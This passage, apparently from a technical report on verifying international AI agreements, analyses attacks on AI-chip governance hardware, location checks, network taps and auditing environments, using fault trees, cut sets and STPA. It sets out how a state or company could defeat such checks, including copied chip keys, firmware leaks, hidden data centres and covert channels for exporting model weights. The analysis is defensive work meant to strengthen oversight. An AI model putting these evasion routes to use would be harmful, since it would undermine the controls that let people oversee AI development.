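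| 1,254 | Over 99.9% | 71% |

The argument is strong if most contributors understand that the work is forbidden. But an engineer who improves a training program may not know where it will run or what limit the treaty sets. Crypto AG employed many people for decades while only a few knew the secret. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but a state could deter all of them at once by threatening their families.

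Exposure does not always end a deception. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 on suspicion of spying. His later public account led several customers to cancel or suspend their contracts, but Iran kept buying the company's machines.

The verifier can make the layers less dependent on the accomplices by choosing whom to interview instead of accepting the prover's list. Electricians, delivery drivers and former employees may have noticed unexplained equipment without knowing what it was for. The violator can't vet all of them for loyalty without telling more people that there is something to hide.

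## Published threat analyses of governance hardware for AI chips

Hardware checks would make a verifier rely less on what people are willing to reveal, as long as the prover cannot defeat the hardware. Several researchers who propose governance hardware (features in or beside an AI chip that report or restrict its use) have also published analyses of how it could fail.

*Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Washington think tank CNAS, sorts attackers by how much they fear discovery. In minimally adversarial settings, they spend little and are very anxious not to get caught. In covertly adversarial settings, they spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, and in openly adversarial ones they don't care who finds out. The report warns that commercial versions of the technology usually can't withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled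 Governance Mechanisms*, published the same month, reaches a similar conclusion about the security features of NVIDIA's H100, according to Samar Ansari's 2026 review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

Later that year, *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed flexHEG, the secured processor beside the AI chip. *Part II* of a longer report for a UK research agency (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) set out the technical options and the threats. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed thousands of small circuits that prevent a chip from working without permission. The table compares these two analyses with Ansari's review and the attacks that O'Gara and colleagues describe.

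| Analysis | Form | Attackers considered | Weak points with wide effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Gara and colleagues | Prose list for each of four mechanisms | CNAS's three settings | A few compromised chips that link separate clusters |
| Petrie and Aarne | List of six attack classes, then four scenarios | Companies, states and thieves | A lone tamper sensor; firmware that one employee could leak |
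| Petrie | Two tables of attacks and countermeasures | A secret group with $1 billion; at worst, a state | An authorisation key that one party controls |
| Ansari | Review of 20 mechanisms, with three tiers of attacker | Companies, non-state groups and states | A single enclosed processor; one party's power to disable chips |

These analyses share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be. James Petrie worked on three of the four in the table. Onni Aarne co-wrote the CNAS and flexHEG reports, and Gabriel Kulp, lead author on RAND's report, is one of O'Gara's co-authors.

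None of the four analyses in the table includes an attack tree. Petrie's tables are the closest to an FMEA, with a row for each attack and a column of countermeasures, but they do not show which attacks would have to succeed together. A limited initial literature search found no attack tree or FMEA of a complete AI verification design, though one may exist.

### Six classes of attack in four scenarios

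In an appendix, Petrie and Aarne list six classes of attack on flexHEG:

- exploiting flaws in the firmware
- exploiting gaps in the rules, so that the processor misclassifies a forbidden workload
- physically tampering with the parts that enforce restrictions
- using back doors that someone inserted during design or manufacture
- secretly changing how chips are connected, for instance by joining clusters that are supposed to be separate
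- attacking the systems that authorise devices, for instance by stealing keys

They then consider four uses of the hardware, each with its own likely attacker.

| Use | Likely attacker | Dangers that Petrie and Aarne emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A company that wants to avoid detection | Firmware flaws it can deny knowing about; tampering with a few chips; ambiguous rules; hidden connections |
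| Treaty verification | A state that wants to avoid detection | Weaknesses it introduced while helping to design or make the hardware |
| Treaty enforcement | A state that may break the treaty openly | Firmware flaws or tampering methods that work on its whole stock of chips; sabotage by another state |
| Protecting AI models | Outside thieves or a rogue employee | Compromise of a single device |

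A company would probably involve only a few trusted employees in a violation because it would fear whistleblowers, although Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state might use hundreds of specialists for a secret violation and thousands for an open one.

The effect of physical tampering depends on what the hardware is used for. In treaty verification, opening a device helps the prover only if inspectors fail to notice, so the minimal cut set is {tampering, missed detection}. In treaty enforcement, a state that no longer minds being discovered only needs to tamper, so the set is {tampering}. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification, but for enforcement they want one that permanently disables the chip when tampered with.

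Self-disabling enclosures create a danger of their own. If 100,000 enclosures each gave a false alarm once every 100 years on average, the owner would lose the contents of almost three enclosures a day. A hostile state could also try to build in a way to trigger them.

The number of devices an attacker must compromise also depends on the goal. Stealing a model might take only one, whereas evading a licensing scheme could mean modifying thousands or millions. A single chip can therefore be a single point of failure for a leak, but tampering with it hardly affects the verifier's chance of detecting a large training run. A firmware flaw common to every chip poses a much greater risk of a missed violation, because the prover does not have to open each device.

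### Cluster limits and location checks

One proposed mechanism would limit how many AI chips can exchange data quickly, to prevent large training runs. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could pass results between clusters that each stay within the limit.

Suppose a prover has 100 clusters of 1,000 chips and compromises one chip in each. Inspectors who always recognise tampering and examine a random 1 per cent of the chips would still miss all 100 compromised ones about 37 per cent of the time. If the prover had to tamper with every chip, they would detect the tampering on the first chip they examined.

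The same researchers discuss attacks on chip location checks. In these checks, a server in a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a private key. The round-trip time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark, because signals cannot travel faster than light. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip with a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds over fibre can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. With several landmarks, the verifier can narrow the chip's position to a region. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

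O'Gara and colleagues divide the attacks into three classes:

- **Response times.** A slow reply makes the location less certain. The verifier could assume the worst, at the risk of accusing an honest owner with a congested network. An unexpectedly fast connection is more serious because it can make a chip seem closer than it is.
- **Landmarks.** An attacker could put them out of action or corrupt their clocks. Some methods still work if a limited share of the landmarks are compromised.
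- **Chips.** If an owner copied a chip's private key to another device, that device could answer from the permitted location while the chip was elsewhere.

Extra landmarks protect well against the loss or corruption of a few, but not against a copied key, because they would all measure the distance to the wrong device. The landmarks may also share an internet provider, which could help the owner manipulate many measurements at once, or a calibration that converts times into distances. A fault tree for a false location would therefore include the copied key and the corrupted calibration as cut sets of order one, along with larger cut sets that combine several landmarks.

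### One processor or thousands of blocks

FlexHEG concentrates its checks in a guarantee processor inside a secure enclosure. Petrie and Aarne favour putting this processor on the path data must take into or out of the AI chip, so that the verifier does not have to trust the chip's internal workings. Anything that stopped the processor would then also stop the chip's legitimate work.

Petrie's off-switch spreads control over the chip instead. Each security block does a small part of the chip's normal work, such as routing data, and stops when its permission runs out:

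1. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to an authoriser.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key.
3. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which is part of its circuitry, and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance, and at zero the block stops working.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up around 0.5 per cent of an H100. Petrie argues that this reverses attackers' usual advantage of needing to find only one weakness, because they would have to disable most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

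Ansari considers the single processor easier to harden, because designers can spend their whole security budget on one perimeter, but calls it a single point of failure. The blocks provide redundancy but have no common protective boundary. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against attackers who disturb a block or measure its power use. Despite the single point of failure, Ansari recommends the enclosed processor for international verification, and recommends chips' existing performance counters for domestic rules in the near term.

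The strength of the enclosure is therefore crucial. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. They know of no publicly reported break of these devices, but think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures. An AI chip is also harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat and needs cooling.

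Enclosing a whole rack would be quicker than redesigning each chip, but one breach would expose every chip inside, and technicians would have to open the enclosure for repairs. Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 chips. If a quarter of these had required opening an enclosure, technicians would have had to open a 72-chip rack about once every 100 days.

Designers could reduce the dependence on one processor by using three from different manufacturers and following the majority. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two were corrupt would be about 0.7 per cent. But Petrie and Aarne would have all three run the same instructions, so if the rules had a gap, all three would give the same wrong answer. With a 2 per cent chance of such a gap, the total risk would be about 2.7 per cent, compared with 6.9 per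 cent for one processor.

Petrie and Aarne add that extra processors might make sabotage easier. Whether they do depends on how the system handles disagreement between processors. If any mismatch stopped the chip, one corrupt processor out of three could shut it down. If each processor had the same 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one of the three was corrupt would be 14 per cent.

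A chip could have both designs, since Petrie lists secure enclosures among the defences for security blocks. They also do different jobs, with the blocks controlling whether a chip can run and the guarantee processor checking what it has run.

### What identical blocks have in common

Thousands of copies of a block protect well against an attacker who must alter each one separately. Suppose an attacker must defeat every block and succeeds with each one 99 per cent of the time, independently. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance of a failure that defeats every block at once, such as theft of the authorisation key.

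| Blocks | Attacker defeats every block separately | Attacker succeeds by either route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 2% |
| 10,000 | Almost zero | 2% |

Beyond about 1,000 blocks, adding more barely changes the overall risk. Most of the threats in Petrie's tables, other than those that involve altering individual blocks, belong to the shared 2 per cent. If all the blocks have the same design and public key, a stolen private key, a mistake in the licence check or a break in the signature algorithm would defeat them all. A back door in the design would also be in every copy. Sudden electrical disturbances can be local or affect a wide area, so they fall between individual and shared threats. Petrie proposes varying the timing of the checks so that one disturbance would not hit all the blocks while they are vulnerable.

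Identical blocks therefore provide redundancy mainly against tampering that an attacker must repeat on each block. Petrie recognises this and recommends mixing several designs on each chip. Some blocks could use different signature algorithms, including ones that resist quantum computers. Others could work without a random-number generator, or use no cryptography and check the licence against a long list of secret bits. Petrie estimates that after five years of use, such a list would still withstand about a year of guessing.

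The authoriser would need to keep copies of those secret bits. If it stored them with its private keys, one break-in could defeat every kind of block. To limit the damage, Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips its own key and requiring several independent parties to approve licences. With ten batches, one stolen key would unlock a tenth of the chips, but a thief who got into a vault holding all ten keys could unlock every chip. The verifier could not replace a stolen key on existing chips unless the designers had included a spare, because the matching public key is part of the circuit.

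Having to sign so many licences makes the key harder to protect. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, or about 23,000 licences a second. Unless one signature could cover many blocks, an authoriser would need its keys in constant use, whereas ICANN can keep its key in a safe between quarterly ceremonies.

For an honest owner, however, each block is a single point of failure, because the chip needs all of them and a fault in any one could stop it or corrupt its results. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of such a fault, about 1 per cent of chips would be affected. Mixed designs add to this problem, since losing the key or secrets for one kind of block would disable the chip even if the others still worked. The circuit that passes messages between the blocks and the authoriser is also a single point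 of failure for legitimate use, although it needs no secrets.

### Dependencies that recur

The proposals differ in where they place the checks, but they rely on many of the same things.

| Dependency | Effect of compromise | Effect of loss or failure | Proposed remedy | Discussed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation keys | Valid licences for every chip that accepts the key | Chips stop when their licences expire | Approval by several parties; separate keys; backups | Petrie; Petrie and Aarne |
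| Firmware signing | Chips accept altered firmware | Nobody can repair flaws | A separate processor with open firmware | Petrie and Aarne; Ansari |
| Chip designer | The same hidden flaw in every copy | No integration of new mechanisms | Open or varied designs | Petrie and Aarne; O'Gara and colleagues |
| Foundry (chip factory) | Altered circuits throughout a production run | No new chips | Taking apart a sample of chips | Petrie; Ansari |
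| Enclosure | Access to everything inside | False alarms disable equipment | Several independent sensors and layers | Petrie and Aarne; O'Gara and colleagues |
| Update process | Rules that allow violations or block legitimate work | Rules become outdated | Approval by *k* of *n* parties | Petrie and Aarne |

Some rows could merge in practice. A chip designer typically signs its own firmware, as NVIDIA does in its attestation system, and the body that issues licences might also approve updates. The update process has the widest reach because an update can change who must approve later ones. A corrupt majority that controlled it just once could remove the other parties and keep control permanently.

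Other shared dependencies are easy to miss because each device appears to have its own protection. Petrie and Aarne discuss an enclosure design in which tampering destroys a secret that is unique to the device and that the chip needs to decrypt its firmware. But the firmware could be the same on every chip. They note that one rogue employee at the manufacturer might leak it, and an attacker with that copy could get around the protection on every device.

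Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than tampering with individual chips, because one back door could affect an entire production run. If 1 per cent of chips had been altered, inspectors who took apart a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. If every chip had the back door, they would need to take apart only one, provided they could recognise the back door. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the small features and many layers of modern chips make hidden changes harder to find. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined threats from chip design through to manufacture and concluded that no single countermeasure gives enough protection.

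The foundry is also hard to duplicate. Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced chips, with Samsung and Intel as the main alternatives. This concentration would help governments require governance features in new chips. But Ansari warns that the opportunity may pass before the hardware is ready, citing an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread use another four years. If China made its own advanced chips, the world would depend less on TSMC, but a verifier checking China would have to inspect or trust a foundry in China.

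## Mapping two complete verification designs

Governance hardware would be only one part of a verification regime. The six layers that Baker and colleagues describe would together establish all four subgoals. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how two hostile governments could check each other's known data centres without a chip that both trust. Neither source includes a fault tree or a dependency graph, so the trees, cut sets and rankings below are an original analysis of the published descriptions. The failure probabilities are invented.

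### Six layers and four subgoals as one tree

To hide a violation, a prover has to get past every layer, but only for one subgoal. The tree for a missed violation therefore starts with an OR gate that has four inputs, one for each subgoal, and each input is an AND gate over the six layers. If M(1A) means that all six layers miss a false declaration, and so on for the other subgoals, then

T = M(1A) + M(1B) + M(2A) + M(2B)

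If the 24 misses were separate events, the tree would have four minimal cut sets, each of order six. If each miss had a probability of 0.2, the chance that all six layers failed for at least one subgoal would be about 4 × 0.2⁶, or 1 in 3,900.

In practice, the layers share dependencies. For each mechanism from Baker and colleagues, the table below lists what it would rely on that another layer also uses or could use.

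| Subgoal | On-chip features | Network taps | Analog sensors | Three personnel layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: declarations accurate | Chip maker | Vetted devices; trusted cluster | Trusted cluster | People who know |
| 1B: declared uses comply | Chip maker; tests | Trusted cluster; tests | Trusted cluster; tests | People who know |
| 2A: no hidden use of known clusters | Chip maker; chip inventory | Vetted devices; trusted cluster; chip inventory | Vetted devices; trusted cluster; chip inventory; usage declarations | People who know |
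| 2B: no hidden clusters | Finding factories and older chips | Finding factories and older chips | Finding factories and older chips | People who know |

The trusted cluster would analyse the tap records, re-run samples of the declared work, interpret the sensor readings and test the declared models. For subgoal 1B, both off-chip layers depend on this cluster, so they amount to one check unless the verifier runs two clusters. The sensor check also depends on the prover's declarations, because the verifier compares the readings with them.

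For subgoal 2A, the relevant events are:

- O: the on-chip features fail.
- C: someone compromises the trusted cluster.
- V: the joint vetting overlooks a flaw that affects both taps and sensors.
- N and S: the taps and the sensors, respectively, fail through a weakness of their own.
- A: the people who know stay silent, and intelligence agencies find nothing.

Assuming that the inventory is complete, the tree reduces to

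M(2A) = O·A·(C + V + N)·(C + V + S) = O·A·(C + V + N·S)

The minimal cut sets are {O, A, C}, {O, A, V} and {O, A, N, S}. A prover could therefore hide a run from all six layers with three events. If A has a probability of 0.3, C and V 0.05 each, and the others 0.2 each, the layers miss the run about 0.8 per cent of the time.

The chip maker could reduce the order to two. The verifier may want to re-run declared work on the same model of chip that the prover uses, and Baker and colleagues warn that a back door in those chips could compromise the result. A back door (B) might defeat both the on-chip features and the trusted cluster, making {B, A} a cut set. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the prover's code to run on the verifier's own hardware, or predicting what the chips should do and comparing the predictions with physical measurements. The verifier could also emulate the chips in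 software, but one of their interviewees put the overhead at around 10,000 times, which would limit emulation to very small samples.

The personnel layers offer some protection against this attack. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip design needs several approvals, so many people in the company would normally know about it. A state that adds a back door must therefore keep more people quiet. Treating B and A as independent would understate the verifier's chance of finding out.

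For subgoal 1B, the most important shared support is the set of tests. If the prover's chips and the trusted cluster run the same tests, and the tests cannot detect a forbidden capability, all three technical layers will approve the model. Staff could still report the capability if they knew about it, but if nobody at the developer had noticed it, the tests would be a single point of failure for all six layers. Baker and colleagues treat the quality of tests as a separate unsolved problem, but suggest using different test data on and off the chips.

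### Hidden clusters are the weakest row

Subgoal 2B covers secret data centres and secret clusters inside known ones. Chips that refuse non-compliant work can guard against both, but not by technical means alone. They help only if every factory builds in the lock, and older chips have none. Baker and colleagues say that someone must first find the factories, and perhaps the older clusters, probably with non-technical methods and satellite images. They say that a similar analysis applies to locked server enclosures, and that existing chips are also a challenge for tracking chips from factory to destruction.

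Let F mean that the prover has chips the verifier never found. This defeats all three technical layers at once. Let L, H and E be the separate failures of the chip locks, the tracking and the enclosures:

M(2B) = A·(F + L)·(F + H)·(F + E) = A·(F + L·H·E)

So far this looks like a technical safeguard backed up by a human one. But the verifier would look for the missing chips mainly through informants, staff and intelligence agencies, which are the same sources that make up the personnel layers. If the same people know about the chips and the cluster, F occurs when they stay silent (A) and satellite images show nothing (I). Substituting A·I for F gives

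M(2B) = A·I + A·L·H·E

The smallest cut set is {A, I}, and neither event requires the prover to break any verification technology. If A has a probability of 0.3, I has 0.5 and each of the others has 0.2, the layers miss a hidden cluster about 15 per cent of the time, nearly 19 times the figure for 2A. An analyst who gave F the same overall probability but treated it as independent of A would estimate less than 5 per cent.

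Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement rather than a layer, because they could miss an underground or underwater site. They add that a state building under water might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, which would create more potential informants. Making I more likely can therefore make A less likely.

Records from the suppliers of other data-centre equipment would give the verifier another source of evidence. If these records had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing the cluster, the miss rate would fall from 15 to about 8 per cent. Improving the on-chip locks could not lower the miss rate as much, because even perfect locks would leave {A, I} in place.

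### A system without a mutually trusted chip

Cankaya assumes that each government colludes with all its companies and has the best cyber capabilities in the world. The system exists only on paper, and the draft asks readers to find mistakes in it. The following steps trace one customer's request through it:

1. The request enters a group of AI servers through a link with a tap, and the answer leaves through the same link. The tap processes both as part of a continuous stream of data, without identifying them.
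2. The tap computes hashes of the stream and sends only the signed hashes out of the building, which commits the prover to a record of the traffic.
3. An optical splitter gives both sides identical copies of the hashes. Each side records the arrival times, because timestamps from the tap could conceal secrets in their last digits.
4. The prover recomputes the hashes to check the tap, stores the traffic and lists what work each group of hashes represents.
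5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends them through a one-way link to an auditing environment, a small isolated set of computers inside the prover's data centre.
6. The prover supplies the matching traffic. The prover, the verifier and a third party each have a computer in the auditing environment that they trust, and all three computers receive the same data.
7. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats the AI computation and tests whether the work was allowed.
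8. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a minimal result goes to both sides.

If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover has failed the challenge. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the prover may have made a false claim or the equipment may be faulty, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the three computers disagree, and in that case no result leaves.

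Cankaya's design removes the mutually trusted chip as a single point of failure. Each side relies on its own processors and observes what the other side's processors send. Both sides have to trust only parts without any digital logic, such as optical splitters and one-way links. The simplest splitter is made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Baker and colleagues would instead have both sides vet a common device, but Cankaya argues that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

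The design also avoids relying on a single supply chain, because the three computers would come from different ones and have different hardware and software. For heavy calculations, each party could attach an ordinary AI chip to a small, secure computer. The small computer would give the chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so a compromised chip could not copy that answer. This addresses much of the danger from the chip maker in the six-layer scheme. But if the prover's chips and the auditing chips had the same back door, which changed their results in the same way, the results would still match.

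### Requiring all three computers to agree

A prover that wanted to hide a violation could easily make its own computer report compliance, so only the third party's computer keeps the verifier's from being a single point of failure. The table shows what else would have to fail under Cankaya's rule and under an alternative that releases a result when any two computers agree.

| Aim of the cheating side | All three must agree | Any two are enough |
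|---|---|---|
| Prover wants a false report of compliance | Both other computers must fail | One other computer must fail |
| Verifier wants to send out a secret | Both other computers must fail | One other computer must fail |
| Either side wants to block a true result | Nothing else has to fail | One other computer must fail |

Requiring all three to agree protects better against missed violations and leaks, but it gives each side a veto. A prover could use its veto whenever an audit was about to expose a violation. The disagreement would be visible, but it might look like a malfunction.

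Suppose each computer has a 1 per cent chance of a fault in any audit. Out of 3,000 audits, about 89 would end in disagreement by accident. If 0.1 per cent of the prover's work were forbidden, about three of the audits would contain it, and blocking those three would hardly change the total. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an acceptable number of faults, partly because a deliberate fault can leak one bit of information to the verifier, but in this example such a limit would not catch the prover. Repeating the audits that ended in disagreement would work better, because accidental faults would rarely recur on the same sample, while the prover would have to block the same three every time.

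The risk of leaks also depends on the number of auditing environments. If each of 50 data centres had its own environment, with an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 39 per cent. A single shared environment would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its secrets there, and one breach could expose data from every site.

Cankaya's fallback is to replace the auditing environment with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without revealing its data. Cankaya cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of a day's proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the work was non-compliant. With this fallback, none of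 the verifier's computers would need access to the prover's secrets, but the proofs would still refer to hashes from the taps. The proofs also can't yet efficiently reproduce the exact rounding errors of AI chips.

### What the system still rests on

In a dependency graph of this system, most of the arrows eventually lead to the people who guard the building. Guards and inspectors must ensure that nobody replaces a tap, adds a cable or swaps a splitter. They need to know who enters and what those people touch, but they do not need to examine the inside of every chip. Cankaya suggests teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another.

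Cankaya expects deterrence to help, because a prover that wants to stay hidden loses if a single check exposes it. But the prover could rehearse an attack on copies of the equipment and wait to use it until it was reliable. If several checks depend on the same guards, corrupting those guards could also defeat all of the checks at once.

The design also depends on correct installation. The draft assumes a working system and leaves secure installation and how to power the taps for later. A tap connected to the wrong fibre would produce correct hashes of the wrong traffic.

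The taps must also cover every route by which the prover could communicate with the servers. Checking 3,000 random samples gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation that affects 0.1 per cent of the recorded work, however large the data centre is. But traffic that bypassed the taps would produce no hashes, so sampling could not detect it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates, from a three-week survey, that defences against such bypasses would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the monitored cluster, if the building is guarded.

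Memory challenges, an optional second source of evidence, could make complete tapping less critical. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen parts of it. If the machine was using some of that memory for hidden work, it could not answer correctly in time. Cankaya says nobody has yet shown that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

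The draft leaves open where the verifier would be and what equipment would represent it. The verifier might have an office or a device in or near the prover's building. Someone could drop some of the hashes before they reach a place the verifier controls. Cankaya suggests that the taps could also sign running summaries of everything they have sent, which would reveal any gaps.

The two sides would also need a procedure for ambiguous faults. A mismatch could result from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. A prover could hide cheating if innocent explanations were always accepted, but rejecting them all would lead to false accusations. Cankaya says any procedure must end by attributing the mismatch to malice or error, but does not specify the steps.

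Several of these checks rely on exact re-execution. AI chips round their results, and the order of their calculations can affect the last digits. If the auditing computers cannot reproduce those digits, honest computers may produce different results, and a prover may be able to hide messages in the unexplained differences. Cankaya proposes that the prover record details such as the hardware model, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. A prototype has reproduced the rounding of a small language model, but it is not yet efficient.

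### The Oxford gateway

The most detailed proposal for the tapping stage is *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026. Cankaya is the first of its five authors, so the paper is not independent support for the MIRI draft. It describes a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes the traffic and alters it slightly to remove places where the prover could hide messages.

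Some parts of a network message can hold arbitrary values, and the gateway overwrites them with random numbers. Whoever chose those numbers could use them to send messages, so neither side chooses them alone. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. Controlling the result would require compromising both sides' generators, so the cut set for that attack has order two. If either generator stopped, the gateway would eventually run out of numbers, so the cut set for loss of service has order one.

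The proposal covers subgoals 1A and 2A. It makes the results of hidden work harder to get out of the data centre, but does not directly prevent the work itself. The largest remaining gap is that the AI model's own answers could carry hidden messages if the verifier's re-execution is not exact. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, the researchers calculate a worst case of about 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about one kilobit a day.

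The worst case assumes that the chips only answer requests and that the prover controls every answer. The researchers reply that recent work on exact re-execution could bring this leakage close to zero. If so, the gateway would depend on the same technique as the auditing environment. A failure of exact re-execution would then both weaken the check on what the prover computed and let results leak out again.

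They also acknowledge that nobody has tested the full gateway. Their simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a single data-centre link may carry 100 gigabits per second. They point out that other engineers have built components that work at such speeds, and they expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The entire design assumes that data can leave only through the gateway.

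A reader of the MIRI draft raised a more basic objection: the system fails if a government can build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. Both sides would therefore need a chip-tracking method they trust. The author agreed, but left the problem out of scope because the solutions seemed more political than technical. The Oxford paper also excludes subgoal 2B. Strengthening the other three rows of the grid would leave this one, the weakest, unchanged, and might encourage a prover to build in secret instead of misusing a data centre with taps.

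### The remaining single points, ranked

In the six-layer scheme, most of the smallest cut sets for a missed violation have at least two events, so most of the single points of failure below belong to Cankaya's system, considered on its own. Failures that the verifier might never notice rank above those it would see, and within each group, failures that defeat more checks rank higher. No source gives prices for the changes, so identifying the cheapest is a judgement.

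| Rank | Single point | Unwanted outcome | Cheapest change that would require a second failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data centre that the verifier does not know about | Missed violation | Track chips from the factory, so that the prover must also defeat the tracking |
| 2 | Guards and inspectors | Missed violation; leak | Use two teams that answer to different governments and watch each other |
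| 3 | Connection without a tap | Missed violation | Have a separate team measure power use or run memory challenges |
| 4 | Installation of the equipment | Missed violation; leak | Let each side separately re-inspect a random sample afterwards |
| 5 | Shared compliance tests, in both designs | Missed violation | Add tests from a team that has not seen the first set |
| 6 | Procedure for ambiguous faults | Missed violation if lenient; false accusation if strict | Repeat the same audit on different computers before reaching a verdict |
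| 7 | Link to the verifier | Loss of monitoring | Add a second link by another route, with signed summaries to reveal gaps |
| 8 | Any one of the three auditing computers | Loss of monitoring | Give each party a spare, which helps with accidents but not with deliberate vetoes |
| 9 | Prover's stored traffic | False accusation if an honest prover loses it | Keep a second copy on separate equipment in the same data centre |

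## System-theoretic process analysis compared with component trees

Most entries in that ranking are things that can break, leak or go missing. The procedure for ambiguous faults is an exception, because a badly written one could lead to a cheat being excused or an honest prover being condemned even if every tap, computer and inspector did what the design required. Fault trees and FMEA direct attention to failures, so an analyst using them can easily overlook this kind of problem. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which comes from the work of the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the decisions that people and machines make in a system.

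### Losses in which nothing fails

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the argument with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Sensors on the legs reported touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. The programmers had also started the software early to spread the processor's load. The software treated the false signals as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though the legs, sensors and software had all worked as designed.

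In another example, a car rental firm near Seattle's islands fitted its cars with a device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device was a sensible defence against thieves, but it also disabled cars that customers took on ferries. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson explains that engineers usually study a system by dividing it into parts, examining each part and combining the results. This works if the parts behave the same way together as they do separately and do not influence each other through feedback. Software and people often violate both conditions. Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem, in which somebody or something has to keep the whole system within limits.

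### The four steps

An STPA has four steps:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard, whereas a brake failure is only a possible cause of one.
2. **Draw the control structure.** Controllers, which can be people, organisations or software, send commands called control actions and receive feedback. Each controller relies on a process model, its beliefs about whatever it controls.
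3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each control action in turn and looks for situations in which it would lead to a hazard.
4. **Write loss scenarios.** These explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a correct command might not have its intended effect.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

- The controller does not give it when the situation requires it.
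- The controller gives it when it should not, or gives the wrong amount.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

Leveson and Thomas say that these four types are provably complete. Each entry also has to state the situation in which the action is unsafe, because an order to pause a cluster may be right on one day and wrong on the next. The analyst lists an unsafe action even if a safeguard should catch it, since the safeguard may fail.

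### A control structure for an AI agreement

The following structure is an illustration. It has five levels, from a treaty body down to a cluster of AI chips.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | Verifier | Sets the rules and the inspection budget | Findings |
| Verifier | National authority | Challenges records; requests access; issues violation notices | Declarations; answers to challenges; sensor records |
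| National authority | Data-centre operator | Licenses work; pauses a cluster | Reports on the work |
| Data-centre operator | Cluster | Starts and stops work | Logs |

The sensor records go directly from the cluster to the verifier, while the declarations pass through the operator and the national authority. An arrow for a control action does not mean that the recipient will comply. For example, a government could refuse the verifier's request for access.

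The main hazards are that a cluster does forbidden work while the verifier believes it is compliant, and that the verifier treats a compliant state as a violator. The table gives one unsafe action of each type.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Unwanted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Verifier does not challenge a power record that the declared work cannot explain | Missed violation |
| Given wrongly | Verifier issues a violation notice when a technical fault caused the mismatch | False accusation |
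| Too late | Verifier challenges a traffic record after the prover's duty to keep the traffic has ended | Missed violation or false accusation |
| Stopped too soon | National authority lifts a pause before the verifier has finished investigating | Missed violation |

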